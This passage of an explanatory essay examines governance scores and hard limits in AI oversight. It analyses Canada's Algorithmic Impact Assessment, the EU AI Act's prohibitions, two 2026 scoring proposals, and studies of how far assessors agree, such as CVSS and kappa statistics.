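# Scores and hard limits in AI oversight: whether decisions can be reproduced and audited, and how the combination fails

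## What a governance score is, and what reproducing or auditing a decision means

Public authorities, companies and outside raters increasingly have to decide how closely to oversee an AI system, or whether to allow it at all. Some now make that decision using a governance score, a number they compute from several properties of the system or its operator. Scores are attractive because two officials with the same file should reach the same decision, and a third should be able to check it later. An official who weighs everything up in private can't guarantee either of these.

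The same decisions also have to respect limits, such as a legal right or a minimum level of safety, that good marks elsewhere must not offset. A score adds things up and lets them offset one another, so these limits ought to stay out of the sum. One question is whether a single procedure can both score and enforce limits. Another is whether scoring produces the agreement and allows the checking that it is meant to. People who argue about this second question often use "reproducible" to mean several different things.

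### Building a score

This method of building a score was in use before it was applied to AI. One guide to it is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written for people who rank countries on matters such as competitiveness. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, wrote it with the European Commission's research centre. The builder chooses indicators, fills gaps in the data, puts everything on a common scale, sets weights, adds up the weighted values, and then tests how much the result depends on those choices.

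In an invented example, a city wants to use an AI system that sorts applications for housing aid. It picks three indicators, which are measured or judged properties of an AI system or its operator, each put on a numerical scale. The first is accuracy on test cases with known answers. The second is the average number of days before a human reviews a contested result. The third is a privacy grade from 1 to 5, which an assessor gives after reading the vendor's documents. The city then decides which raw value of each indicator counts as 0 and which as 100, and how much each indicator matters (its weight).

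| Indicator | Raw value | Scale | Scaled value | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 80% = 0, 100% = 100 | 70 | 0.5 | 35 |
| Days to human review | 6 | 30 days = 0, 0 days = 100 | 80 | 0.3 | 24 |
| Privacy grade | 2 | grade 1 = 0, grade 5 = 100 | 25 | 0.2 | 5 |
| **Score** | | | | | **64** |

The city approves any system that scores 60 or more, so the housing system passes. The threshold is the score at which the decision changes, here 60.

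The arithmetic is simple, but the score depends on how the scales and weights are chosen. If the city had set the bottom of the accuracy scale at 50% instead of 80%, the same system would have earned 44 points for accuracy and 73 in all. The weights matter as much. The OECD holds that weights are "essentially value judgements" however a builder derives them, and giving every indicator the same weight is a judgement too.

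Weights also determine how much of a gain on one indicator makes up for a loss on another. In the city's formula, two extra percentage points of accuracy are worth 5 points, and so is one full privacy grade. A vendor can therefore make up for a worse privacy grade by sorting applications slightly more accurately. Offsetting a bad value on one indicator with good values on others is called compensation. The builder of a score often wants this, since a slow appeal process may be tolerable in a system that rarely errs. But the OECD warns that composite indicators may "disguise serious failings in some dimensions" when their construction is not transparent. Someone who sees only the score of 64 can't tell that the system got 2 out of 5 for privacy.

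The OECD also regarded composite indicators as a way to start a discussion. A governance score with a threshold often settles the decision, so its method must meet a much higher standard.

### Limits that are not weights

Suppose the privacy grade was low because the system passes applicants' medical details to an outside firm, which the law forbids. The city's formula deducts a few points for the breach, but the legislature meant to rule out the practice entirely.

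A hard limit is a normative constraint that its makers intend to hold whatever the other indicators show. Moral philosophers have long made the same distinction between a goal, which one tries to promote, and a side-constraint, which restricts how one may promote it. There are two main reasons for wanting such constraints. The first is that a right protects one person against gains to other people, so a right that gives way once the gains are large enough will fail in exactly the cases where its holder needs it. The second is practical. If officials may weigh a rule case by case, everyone with a strong interest in an exception will present a persuasive case for one.

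The EU's AI Act lists such limits in Article 5. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, describe the listed practices as particularly harmful and abusive, contrary to Union values and in violation of fundamental rights. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Point (e) forbids marketing or using an AI system that builds or enlarges a facial recognition database by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security-camera recordings.

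A police force might be able to show that such a database would help it find missing children sooner. In a weighted score, that benefit would earn points and, if large enough, decide the outcome. Under point (e) it doesn't count, because the ban has no exception for law enforcement. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, reads the omission as a deliberate way to stop people from using police needs to get round the ban. The analysis compares the ban with the EU's data protection law for the police, which can permit very intrusive practices if they are strictly necessary, proportionate and grounded in law. Untargeted scraping seems to fail that test too, so the two laws reach the same result, but the police law does so by balancing competing interests, and the AI Act's ban "does not engage with that balancing at all".

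Many legal rules are softer than this. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows exceptions even within Article 5. The ban on inferring emotions at work or in schools exempts medical and safety uses, and police may use live facial recognition in public where it is strictly necessary for certain listed purposes. Constitutional rights are often softer still. Courts around the world use a balancing or proportionality test to decide how far these rights reach. *Balancing and the structure of constitutional rights* (Moller, 2007) notes that many philosophers reject this approach for moral rights. Anyone who builds a legal right into a procedure therefore has to find out first whether it is a hard limit, because treating every right as absolute misstates the law about as badly as giving every right a weight.

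Applying a hard limit also takes judgment. The scraping ban applies only when four conditions are all met, and one of them depends on whether the scraping was "untargeted", meaning that it took in as much as possible without a focus on particular people. The ban does not cover collecting images of specified individuals or scraping voices. The Bundesnetzagentur therefore says that applying Article 5 takes a case-by-case assessment. In July 2026 legislators added a prohibition on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, effective from 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). If a system was not built for that purpose but could foreseeably do it, the provider's liability depends on whether it had "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which is a matter of degree. A limit is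 hard in the sense that nothing may outweigh it, but two officials can still disagree about whether someone has crossed it.

A hard limit often becomes a floor in a scoring procedure, a minimum value that one indicator must reach. A gate is the step that stops or redirects a case that misses the floor. If the city required a privacy grade of at least 3, the gate would stop the housing system despite its score of 64. Other ways of combining limits and scores vary in how well they protect the limit.

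### Three ways to get the same decision again

Computational reproducibility means that the same recorded inputs and the same rule give the same decision. The city's score meets this definition, because anyone who applies the formula to 94%, 6 days and grade 2 will get 64 and approve the system.

Two officials with the same file may still reach different decisions, because each has to read the vendor's documents and choose a grade. If the first chooses 2 and the second chooses 1, the second official's score is 59 and the city refuses the system. Assessor reproducibility means that different competent assessors, given the same evidence, reach the same decision. Researchers usually study it through inter-rater reliability, a statistic for how far assessors agree. A formula cannot ensure this agreement, because assessors can disagree about the grades that go into it.

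Historical reproducibility means that someone can recreate a past decision after models, data or rules have changed. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, gives an example from automated lending, where the AI makes the decision instead of being the subject of it. A routine refresh of a credit model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, which pushed it across the lender's threshold. An auditor who had only the refreshed model could not reproduce the earlier refusal.

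Han measures how consistent a system's answers are today separately from whether they match its earlier answers. The first measure is calculated by running each test case several times on today's system, taking the share of runs that gave the most common answer, and averaging over the cases. The second is the share of cases in which today's most common answer matches the most common answer at the earlier date. If a system approved a loan last year but refuses it ten times out of ten today, that loan scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

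The same problem affects scores about AI systems. The city's 94% describes one version of the housing system. If the vendor replaces that version, nobody can rerun the accuracy test on it unless someone kept a copy, and the city may have no say in this. Han notes that an institution using an outside provider's model can keep all its own records and still lose the means to replay a decision.

### Being able to check, and being right

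A decision is auditable if an outsider can establish from the records how officials reached it and can test whether it was right. Rerunning a program is not enough. An auditor who reruns the city's spreadsheet and gets 64 again has confirmed only that the calculation is repeatable. The auditor needs the notes and the underlying evidence to find out why the assessor gave privacy a 2 and whether 2 was the correct grade.

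The AI Act as adopted (Council of the EU, 2024) requires providers of high-risk systems (those it regulates most heavily short of a ban) to keep technical documentation for ten years. They must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. An auditor who arrives in year three could therefore find full documentation of the system but no logs of what it did. These duties do not yet apply, because the 2026 amendments moved the Act's core dates for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) reported.

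Validity is a separate requirement that the score measure what the decision ought to depend on. If the privacy grade rewards well-written documents, every official may agree on it and every rerun may confirm it, yet applicants' data may still leak. Han found a similar problem with real credit applications, where a system could be perfectly reproducible but no longer distinguish between applicants, as with a rule that refuses everyone.

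Each of the invented cases below has one of these five properties and lacks the other four.

| Present | The case |
|---|---|
| Computational reproducibility | A vendor's secret formula gives the same verdict for the same entries, but officials fill in the form differently, the vendor overwrites old versions, and the entries count policy documents instead of harm. |
| Assessor reproducibility | Inspectors who trained together all approve anything from a famous vendor, on instinct, with no written rule, inputs or reasons. |
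| Historical reproducibility | A sealed archive replays every past verdict, random draws included, but new runs on one file differ, officials grade the same evidence differently, no outsider can read the archive, and the verdicts have nothing to do with risk. |
| Auditability | A panel records all its evidence, arguments and votes, so an outsider can show that it answered the wrong question. It followed no fixed rule, another panel would have voted otherwise, and the vendor has since withdrawn the model. |
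| Validity | Assessors' private hunches about risk are right on average, but they scatter widely, change from day to day and leave no record. |

Validity depends partly on reliability, though. When assessors' hunches vary widely, they are valid only on average, and the verdict on any single system may be far off. Poor agreement between assessors therefore limits how far anyone can trust an individual decision, even when the scheme is designed to measure the right thing.

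### Who scores AI, and what would count as evidence

Governments already use governance scores. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, for example, is a mandatory scored questionnaire for automated decision systems. Policy researchers have also proposed indices, and commercial raters have entered the field. *A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability* (Shashoua, 2026) describes examples of both. The Prosocial AI Index, proposed by the policy researcher Cornelia Walther, is a dashboard of 16 colour-rated cells. The AIQ Score, which the Chicago firm AIQA Global launched in April 2026, rates an organisation's governance of AI from 0 to 200 using 250 data points.

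Chase Malackowski, who developed the AIQ method, told Shashoua that the ratings "are all reproducible", and that the firm could go back and grade a company on the systems it had two years earlier and get the same rating. He was claiming computational and historical reproducibility, and the historical claim holds only if the company's records from two years ago survive. Neither would show that two assessors would fill in the 250 data points alike, or that a company with a high score causes less harm.

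Those gaps call for different kinds of evidence. A published procedure is enough to test computational reproducibility, because anyone can redo the arithmetic. To test agreement between assessors, researchers have to give several people the same file and compare their answers. What a formula does to a hard limit is largely a mathematical question, which a proof or a counterexample can settle without field data. Validity is harder to establish, and the best evidence comes from watching scores in use, where people have reasons to influence them, and from inquiries and court cases after a scoring system has done damage. Audits show whether an outsider could find the error from the records.

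## Three published procedures, calculated step by step

Since April 2019, Canada has required federal departments to complete its Algorithmic Impact Assessment for their automated decision systems, according to *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024). The other two procedures are proposals from 2026: PHP-AIO, from the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, and the AI Deployment Authorisation Score, from a single engineer.

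### Canada's questionnaire and its four levels

The department that wants to use a system fills in the questionnaire itself. The Government of Canada's current version has 65 questions about risk. The points for the answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
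| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

Another 41 questions cover mitigation, or what the department does about the risks. They are worth up to 77 points, with 10 for consulting people and 67 for measures such as audit trails, bias tests and privacy assessments. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets 15% off its raw score, and one that earns less gets no reduction. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

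The level in turn determines what the department has to do. These are some of the duties in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

| Level | Score | Outside review | Decisions about clients | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | One expert or a journal article | The system may decide alone | None |
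| III | 51–75% | One expert or a journal article | A human must be able to intervene and must make the final decision | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Two experts or a journal article | Same as Level III | Treasury Board |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets out amendments to the directive. According to the government's current page on the tool, the extent of human involvement still depends on the level, and Government of Canada (2025) guidance on peer review still sets a minimum of one expert for Levels II and III.

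The line between Level II and Level III matters most for the people affected, because a machine may decide alone at Level II but not at Level III. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer. For those systems, the duty changes less between the two levels, since an officer may already be making the final decision.

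No score rules a system out. Even a system with the maximum score can go ahead if the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, approves it. At every level, departments must consult their lawyers, monitor outcomes and tell people how they can challenge a decision. The score has no category for illegality, so a lawyer has to catch any system that would break the law.

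Dawn Hall, who advises the Treasury Board team in charge of the tool, told Kaye that the government uses a score to tie the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk. The team sets the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others. Using personal data, for instance, adds points, which helps explain why the data section is worth slightly more than the section on what the system may do to people.

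### What one mitigation point can do

Eighty percent of 77 is 61.6, so a department needs at least 62 mitigation points to earn the deduction. For example, a system might have a raw score of 88.

| Mitigation points | Current score | Percentage of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 88 | 52.1% | III |
| 62 | 88 × 0.85 = 74.8 | 44.3% | II |

With one more mitigation point, the department no longer needs approval from its most senior official or a human to make the final decision. The training courses required at Level III also stop being compulsory. The extra point has the same effect for any raw score from 87 to 99. It also lowers scores of 129 to 149 from Level IV to Level III, and scores of 44 to 49 from Level II to Level I.

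Rewarding mitigation makes sense, because a system with a good audit trail and a working appeal process is probably less dangerous than one without them, and departments should have a reason to build these things. But the deduction is all or nothing, so a department with 61 points gets the same treatment as one with none, and points beyond 62 earn nothing more. The mitigation also doesn't have to address the risks that produced the raw score. A department can score zero on consultation and still qualify, because the 67 points for technical and procedural measures are enough. Kaye's account of the team's reasoning contains no explanation for the 80% or the 15%.

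Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists many mitigation questions in two forms, "Will you" for the design phase and "Have you" for the later one. A department can therefore earn the deduction the first time with promises, but it loses the deduction the second time if it has not kept enough of them.

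The government also states that carrying out the measures required at a level does not change the level, and that only a new assessment can. Yet some of those measures, such as staff training and an analysis of how a system affects people of different genders, ages and backgrounds, overlap with the mitigation questions. A department that carries out the measures required at Level III may therefore earn points towards leaving Level III at its next assessment.

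### Severe effects and a moderate level

The impact section covers how badly a system could affect people's rights, dignity, health and finances, and whether the damage could be reversed. Suppose a department gets all 52 points there and none anywhere else. Its score is 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is Level II, where the system may decide without a human.

That exact pattern is unlikely in practice. A decision with very serious effects on individuals will usually involve their personal information, which adds points in the data section, and it will fall under some heading in the decision section, such as health or social assistance. Even the 52 points may be hard to reach, because the question about harm to people the system leaves out appears only if the system covers fewer than all clients. A department can't both answer that question and report that the system covers everyone.

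A less extreme pattern of answers can produce the same result. Adding the maximum scores for the decision section (8) and the project section (22) brings the total to 82, or 48.5%, which is still Level II. The sections on the system, the algorithm and the data must add at least five more points for the score to be clearly in Level III.

A department could write its own simple program to cancel disability benefits under fixed rules. The section totals in this example are invented, but each is within its limit: 45 for impact, 6 for the decision, 8 for the project, 3 for the system, 2 for the algorithm and 20 for data. They add up to 84 points, or 49.7%. The program would be allowed to cut off someone's income without a human looking at the case, because its technical simplicity and fairly ordinary data offset its high impact score. The tool has no floor to prevent this compensation. A floor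 could be a single rule, such as "any very high impact on rights means at least Level III".

Level IV depends on data in a similar way. Without points from the data section, a system can score at most 114, or 67%, however severe its effects. It needs 129 points to be clearly in Level IV, so at least 15 must come from data. If the department has earned the mitigation deduction, the system needs a raw score of 152, including at least 38 points from data. Few systems that decide about people would score zero on data, but one that uses a small amount of well-controlled data might well score below 38.

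### Rounding, and answers nobody knows

Level II ends at 50% and Level III begins at 51%. A score of 85 is 50.3% and a score of 86 is 50.9%, so both fall between the published ranges. Rounding to the nearest percent puts 85 in Level II and 86 in Level III, while always rounding down puts both in Level II. Scores of 43, 127 and 128 have the same problem at the other boundaries. These gaps are small, but computational reproducibility requires a rule for every score.

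Neither the directive nor the Government of Canada's page on the tool contains a rounding rule. The tool is open source, and its README file explains how the software stores points. For example, an answer with the internal name "item1-3" is the first option for its question and is worth 3 points. The file doesn't cover rounding either, so anyone who needs the rule has to read the scoring code or run test cases.

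Published assessments show part of what the software does. In one from Public Services and Procurement Canada, the federal purchasing department, a raw score of 54 and a mitigation score of 37 produced a current score of 46. Taking 15% off 54 leaves 45.9, so the tool rounded the result. The immigration department's assessment (IRCC, 2023) had a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35, and received no deduction. If both used the same version of the tool, its cut-off was 36 or 37 points, far below today's 62.

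The versions also differ in other ways. Two of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concern systems for handling benefit claims. One system scored 30 and was Level I, while the other scored 27 and was Level II. No single maximum score can produce both results, because 27 points exceed 25% only if the maximum is below 108, and 30 points stay below 26% only if it is above 115. Anyone who wants to recreate an old level therefore needs both the department's answers and the version of the tool it used.

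The government's most questionable rule is that a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should "select the lowest score option". This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department that doesn't know whether it has an audit trail gets no credit for one. But it isn't cautious for risk questions, where a department that doesn't know whether a risk exists gets the same score as if it didn't.

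Suppose a system would score 88 if the department had all the facts, but the department can't answer two risk questions worth 3 points each. The system then scores 82 and drops from Level III to Level II. A department that investigates less can therefore end up with fewer duties. The instruction isn't limited to the first assessment, which weakens the defence that much is unknown early in a project and a second assessment follows. The Government of Canada also gave the same instruction for an earlier version of the questionnaire.

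A few questions in the 2025 wording do have an "Unsure" option, including one on whether the training data contain biases that could lead to discrimination. That would be the honest answer for many departments. But if "Unsure" carries more points than "No", departments following the instruction to pick the lowest score would choose "No". The online tool also defaults to a low score. In version 0.10.0 of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a blank form displays a score of 0 and Level 1.

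### PHP-AIO: a legal duty inside a weighted sum

In *When Not to Automate*, Santander researchers Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) propose a procedure for deciding whether a company should hand a job over to AI. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit calculations leave out slow losses, such as the know-how that disappears when experienced staff leave. Their lab is piloting the procedure in five jurisdictions, but its weights were set for research and are not Santander policy.

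The job goes through five gates in order and stops at the first one it fails. Higher risk scores are worse.

| Step | Condition for passing | Result of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | At least 15% | Keep the human |
| Loss of unwritten know-how | Below 0.70 | Keep the human |
| Loss of resilience | Below 0.70 | Keep the human |
| Regulatory exposure | Below 0.70 | AI does the work, a human supervises |
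| Loss of trust and morale | Below 0.70 | AI assists, a human decides |
| Weighted composite of the four risks | Below 0.60 | AI does the work, a human supervises |

The cost gate comes first because it takes little effort to check. The gates for know-how and resilience come next because Rodríguez Arias and colleagues consider losses of either irreversible. The composite is meant to catch jobs with several moderate risks but no acute one. A job with all four risks at 0.65 passes every gate but fails the last check, because its composite is also 0.65.

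In the composite, know-how and regulatory exposure each have a weight of 0.30 because the researchers regard both kinds of damage as effectively irreversible. Resilience gets 0.25 because a company can rebuild it, though at high cost, and trust gets 0.15 because it is the easiest to recover. The researchers agreed on these weights among themselves and did not fit them to data on past decisions.

So far this protects a limit better than Canada's tool does, because low cost can't make up for a resilience score of 0.82. The trouble lies inside the regulatory gate. Its score is itself a weighted sum:

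Regulatory exposure = 0.4 × consequences + 0.4 × jurisdiction + 0.2 × cost of reversal

The jurisdiction part of the score includes a yes-or-no field for a legal duty of human review, with a weight of 0.4, alongside the number of audit bodies and any past sanctions. For Spain, the formula multiplies the jurisdiction part by 1.2, divides it by 1.08 to rescale it, and then applies that part's weight in the total score, which is also 0.4. The legal duty therefore adds 0.4 × 1.2 ÷ 1.08 × 0.4, or about 0.18, to a score that must reach 0.70 to trigger supervision. It adds less in countries with a lower multiplier.

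The duty can easily leave the outcome unchanged. Each job below involves sensitive data, and the law requires human review. The first three jobs are invented, and the last comes from the paper.

| Job | Other facts | Consequences | Jurisdiction | Reversal | Total | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants, Spain | Three audit bodies, past sanctions, €500,000 to reverse | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | Passes |
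| Assessing insurance risk, Spain | One audit body, no sanctions, €100,000 to reverse | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.45 | Passes |
| Approving consumer loans, Spain | One audit body, no sanctions, €100,000 to reverse | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.67 | Passes |
| Approving loans, UK | Three audit bodies, past sanctions, €200,000 to reverse | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.85 | Fails |

Job applicants aren't customers and hiring isn't a credit decision, so the first job scores low on consequences even though every other regulatory field is at its maximum. If its remaining risks match those of the invoice-entry job in the paper (0.00, 0.23 and 0.13), its composite is 0.27. Under the protocol, a job with that score is fully automated, although the law requires a human to review the work.

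In an appendix, the designers call such a duty a "hard regulatory constraint, not a soft signal", so they score it 1 or 0, while a softer factor such as past sanctions gets 0.8 or 0.2. This makes the duty count for more within the sum, but low values for other factors can still offset it.

The appendices contain no override for a single job. The closest equivalent is a warning about the whole process, which appears when AI handles at least 80% of the working time, unless the law requires a human step somewhere in the process. The warning never forces a human step back in.

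The purpose of the regulatory score may be part of the explanation. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues define it as the cost of undoing automation if a future law requires human review. A weighted sum suits uncertain future costs, but not a duty that already exists. An extension of the protocol projects scores forward, with regulatory exposure rising by 0.05 a year. Under it, the job-screening role would be approved now and reassessed in three years, when its projected score reaches 0.79, even though the duty of human review already applies to it.

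One extra gate would fix this by ruling out full automation whenever the law requires human review. The form already includes the field this gate needs. The bank's lawyers might stop an unlawful project anyway, but the protocol would still have recorded it as cleared. None of the four main worked examples involves legally required review, so they don't expose the problem.

Another input seems to be scored backwards. The researchers argue that human roles protect a company when something unfamiliar happens, and that removing them makes it brittle. Yet the resilience formula gives a job a lower risk score if its holder detects new kinds of threat. This changes the final resilience score by about 0.17, enough for a job to pass the gate.

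### The AI Deployment Authorisation Score: a floor for every dimension

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a licence for each use of an AI system in a particular place and field. The system gets five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment (whether it behaves as people intend), externality (its effects on third parties), control and auditability. Regulators would set a minimum for each score, which could differ between a hospital in Europe and a power grid in the United States. In high-risk uses, a system that missed any one minimum would not get a licence.

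For uses that involve human safety, critical infrastructure or national security, Saparning adds a stricter test. Each score comes with a confidence interval, a range that reflects uncertainty in the measurement, and the lower end of the range must also clear the floor. With invented numbers, and assuming that a higher score is better throughout:

| Dimension | Score | Confidence interval | Floor |
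|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 80 | 76–84 | 70 |
| Alignment | 75 | 71–79 | 65 |
| Externality | 72 | 68–76 | 65 |
| Control | 92 | 88–96 | 90 |
| Auditability | 85 | 82–88 | 80 |

Every score reaches its floor, so the system would pass the ordinary test, but it fails the stricter one because the true control score might be as low as 88.

Saparning sets separate floors because he expects developers to try to game any requirement that stands between them and a market. If scores could offset one another, a developer could make up for weak human control with high accuracy. He compares the scheme to aviation, where an aircraft in perfect mechanical order is not allowed to fly if its paperwork is deficient. He also treats missing information more strictly than Canada does. His procedure checks for the required evidence before any scoring, and a system without it is refused or sent to a human reviewer.

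*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) proposes a Moral Check Index, which multiplies a weighted score by a gate worth 1 or 0 and requires a result of at least 80 for release. A single breach of a critical safety limit sets the gate, and therefore the index, to 0. The designers chose this rule so that good publicity or documentation could not make up for a safety flaw.

Saparning allows policies for low-risk administrative uses to replace floors with a weighted sum, so a high score in one dimension can again compensate for a low score in another. Compensation may also occur within a dimension before any floor applies. For example, the Externality dimension covers discrimination, job losses and geopolitical effects, and Saparning assigns the EU's protections for fundamental rights to it. A system could discriminate and still reach the floor because it displaces few workers,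 unless the scoring method prevents this.

The formula can't be programmed as written. It approves a system if the smallest of the five scores is at least equal to the threshold, but the threshold is a list of five numbers. Taken literally, this means the smallest score in the table, 72, would have to reach the highest floor, 90, so the system would fail the ordinary test too. The surrounding text makes clear that each score should meet its own floor. The formula also has no rule for the third possible outcome, approval with conditions.

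The direction of the risk score is a more serious problem. Saparning defines risk as "the expected probability and severity of harm", and externality as the magnitude of effects on third parties. On those definitions a higher score means more harm, yet approval requires a score at or above the floor. With a floor of 70, a system with a risk score of 10 would be refused and one with a score of 90 would pass.

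He evidently means the reverse. In his discussion of EU law, a system loses its authorisation when its risk score falls below the threshold, which makes sense only if a higher score means a safer system. Subtracting harm from 100 would solve the problem, but the definition doesn't include that step. Two programmers working from the same paper could therefore build systems that give opposite verdicts on the same evidence, and each could cite a passage in support.

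## Studies of whether assessors reach the same score

Careful drafting could remove the errors in those formulas, but people would still supply most of the numbers, and two people may supply different ones. Scoring does have good evidence in its favour, from seventy years of research by psychologists comparing fixed formulas with expert judgment.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which professionals and a statistical rule had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a recruit would complete training. In nearly every study, the rule did at least as well as the professionals, although they often had more information.

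Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) compared formulas with experts on a larger scale in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formula was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and the expert in 6% to 16%, with no large difference in the rest. Formulas were also more accurate than experienced experts, and experts did worse relative to formulas when they had information from an interview.

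This is partly because experts are inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same invented cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. The book also covers a study in which 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by about three and a half years.

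A formula combines the same information in the same way every time. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested how much this consistency helps. For each of 29 clinical psychologists, he built a formula that imitated that person's diagnoses. Most of the formulas were slightly more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, because they applied the same policy to every case.

Governance scores are consistent in the same way as the formulas Meehl and Grove studied, but they may not be as accurate. Meehl and Grove could measure accuracy because every study had an outcome to check the predictions against. Canada's team and the Santander researchers chose their weights by discussion and had no outcomes to fit them to. Their formulas could still predict well, because the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that a formula with equal weights often predicts nearly as well as one with fitted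 weights. But Dawes's result requires each indicator to point in the right direction, and Santander's resilience formula may fail that condition because it seems to score one input backwards.

The other difficulty is that a governance score's inputs include grades that somebody has to assign, like the city's privacy grade, and two assessors might assign different ones. Many of the formulas in this research instead used test results, ages or numbers of past convictions, which two clerks would copy from a file in the same way. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend splitting a complex decision into parts and having people assess each part independently before they form an overall view. Their advice supports using indicators, but it leaves the final decision to people rather than a threshold.

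### Two assessors and 30 scores

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a method meant to leave assessors as little discretion as possible. An assessor opens named files in a software project and scores each security control, such as a limit on how many requests a user can send, from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). Fixed rules then convert the scores into a feasibility rating for each of 54 known attack techniques.

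An automated solver searched for scores that would make the rules give faulty results, such as rating an attack as easier after a control had become stronger. It found none in 302 checks, so the rules are highly reproducible computationally.

The researchers then had a second assessor independently score 15 controls on two open-source projects, KServe and vLLM, which organisations use to run AI models. Both assessors worked from the same versions of the same files. Their 30 pairs of scores compare as follows:

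| | B gave 0 | B gave 1 | B gave 2 | B gave 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A gave 0** | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| **A gave 1** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| **A gave 2** | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| **A gave 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | 12 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 30 |

They gave the same score 18 times, or 60%. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Assessor A gave a 0 in 13 cases and assessor B in 12, so if both had scattered their scores at random they would still have agreed on 0 about 17% of the time. Adding the other three levels brings chance agreement to 32%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the assessors actually achieved:

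kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.60 − 0.32) ÷ (1 − 0.32) = 0.41

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the same 30 pairs, versions of kappa that give partial credit for near misses are 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how much credit they give. A reader told that a scheme has "a kappa of 0.73" therefore needs to know which version was used.

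Huang and colleagues find it reassuring that 96.7% of the pairs were within one level of each other, but with only four levels on the scale, chance alone would have put 68% of them that close. They also argue that one-level differences are unlikely to change the final ratings much. Their own rules give reason to doubt this, because if a required control scores 0, the defence that depends on it also scores 0, and if that defence is a core one, the attack is given the highest feasibility level. Seven of the twelve disagreements were between 0 and a higher score. The two assessors agreed on whether a control was there at all in 23 of 30 cases, a kappa of 0.52.

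The assessors disagreed for understandable reasons. For example, a project's documentation might describe security scanning that no automated check enforced. One assessor gave KServe's scanning a 0 and the other gave it a 2. When the assessors could not settle such a case by looking again, they used the lower score, which is more cautious than Canada's rule for unknown answers.

The percentages are rough because they come from only two assessors and two projects. The 15 controls were also probably the easy ones to assess, because the researchers picked controls that leave traces in public code. The full scheme has 62 controls, and many depend on internal documents such as supplier reviews and records of incident exercises.

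### Scoring software flaws

Security teams have had much longer to practise with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The analyst answers a short set of questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and whether a victim has to click on something, and a public formula calculates the score from the answers. Under version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take full control of a system scores 9.8, or "critical". If the analyst decides that a victim would have to click first, the score falls to 8.8, or "high".

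Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users. Their answers to some of the scoring questions varied even for very common kinds of flaw. In a follow-up, 59 participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings than before. Some apparent disagreement between assessors is therefore one person's inconsistency over time, which a study can detect only by asking people to score the same thing twice. Most of the users knew about these problems and still found CVSS useful.

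It may well be useful for deciding which of 500 flaws to repair first, since misplacing a few will do little harm. A scheme that permits or refuses a single system depends much more on each answer.

### Experts who disagree on principle

Clearer instructions could settle some disagreements, such as whether a scan that exists only on paper counts as a scan, but others are harder to resolve. The largest study here uses the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated rather than from differences between the raters or from error.

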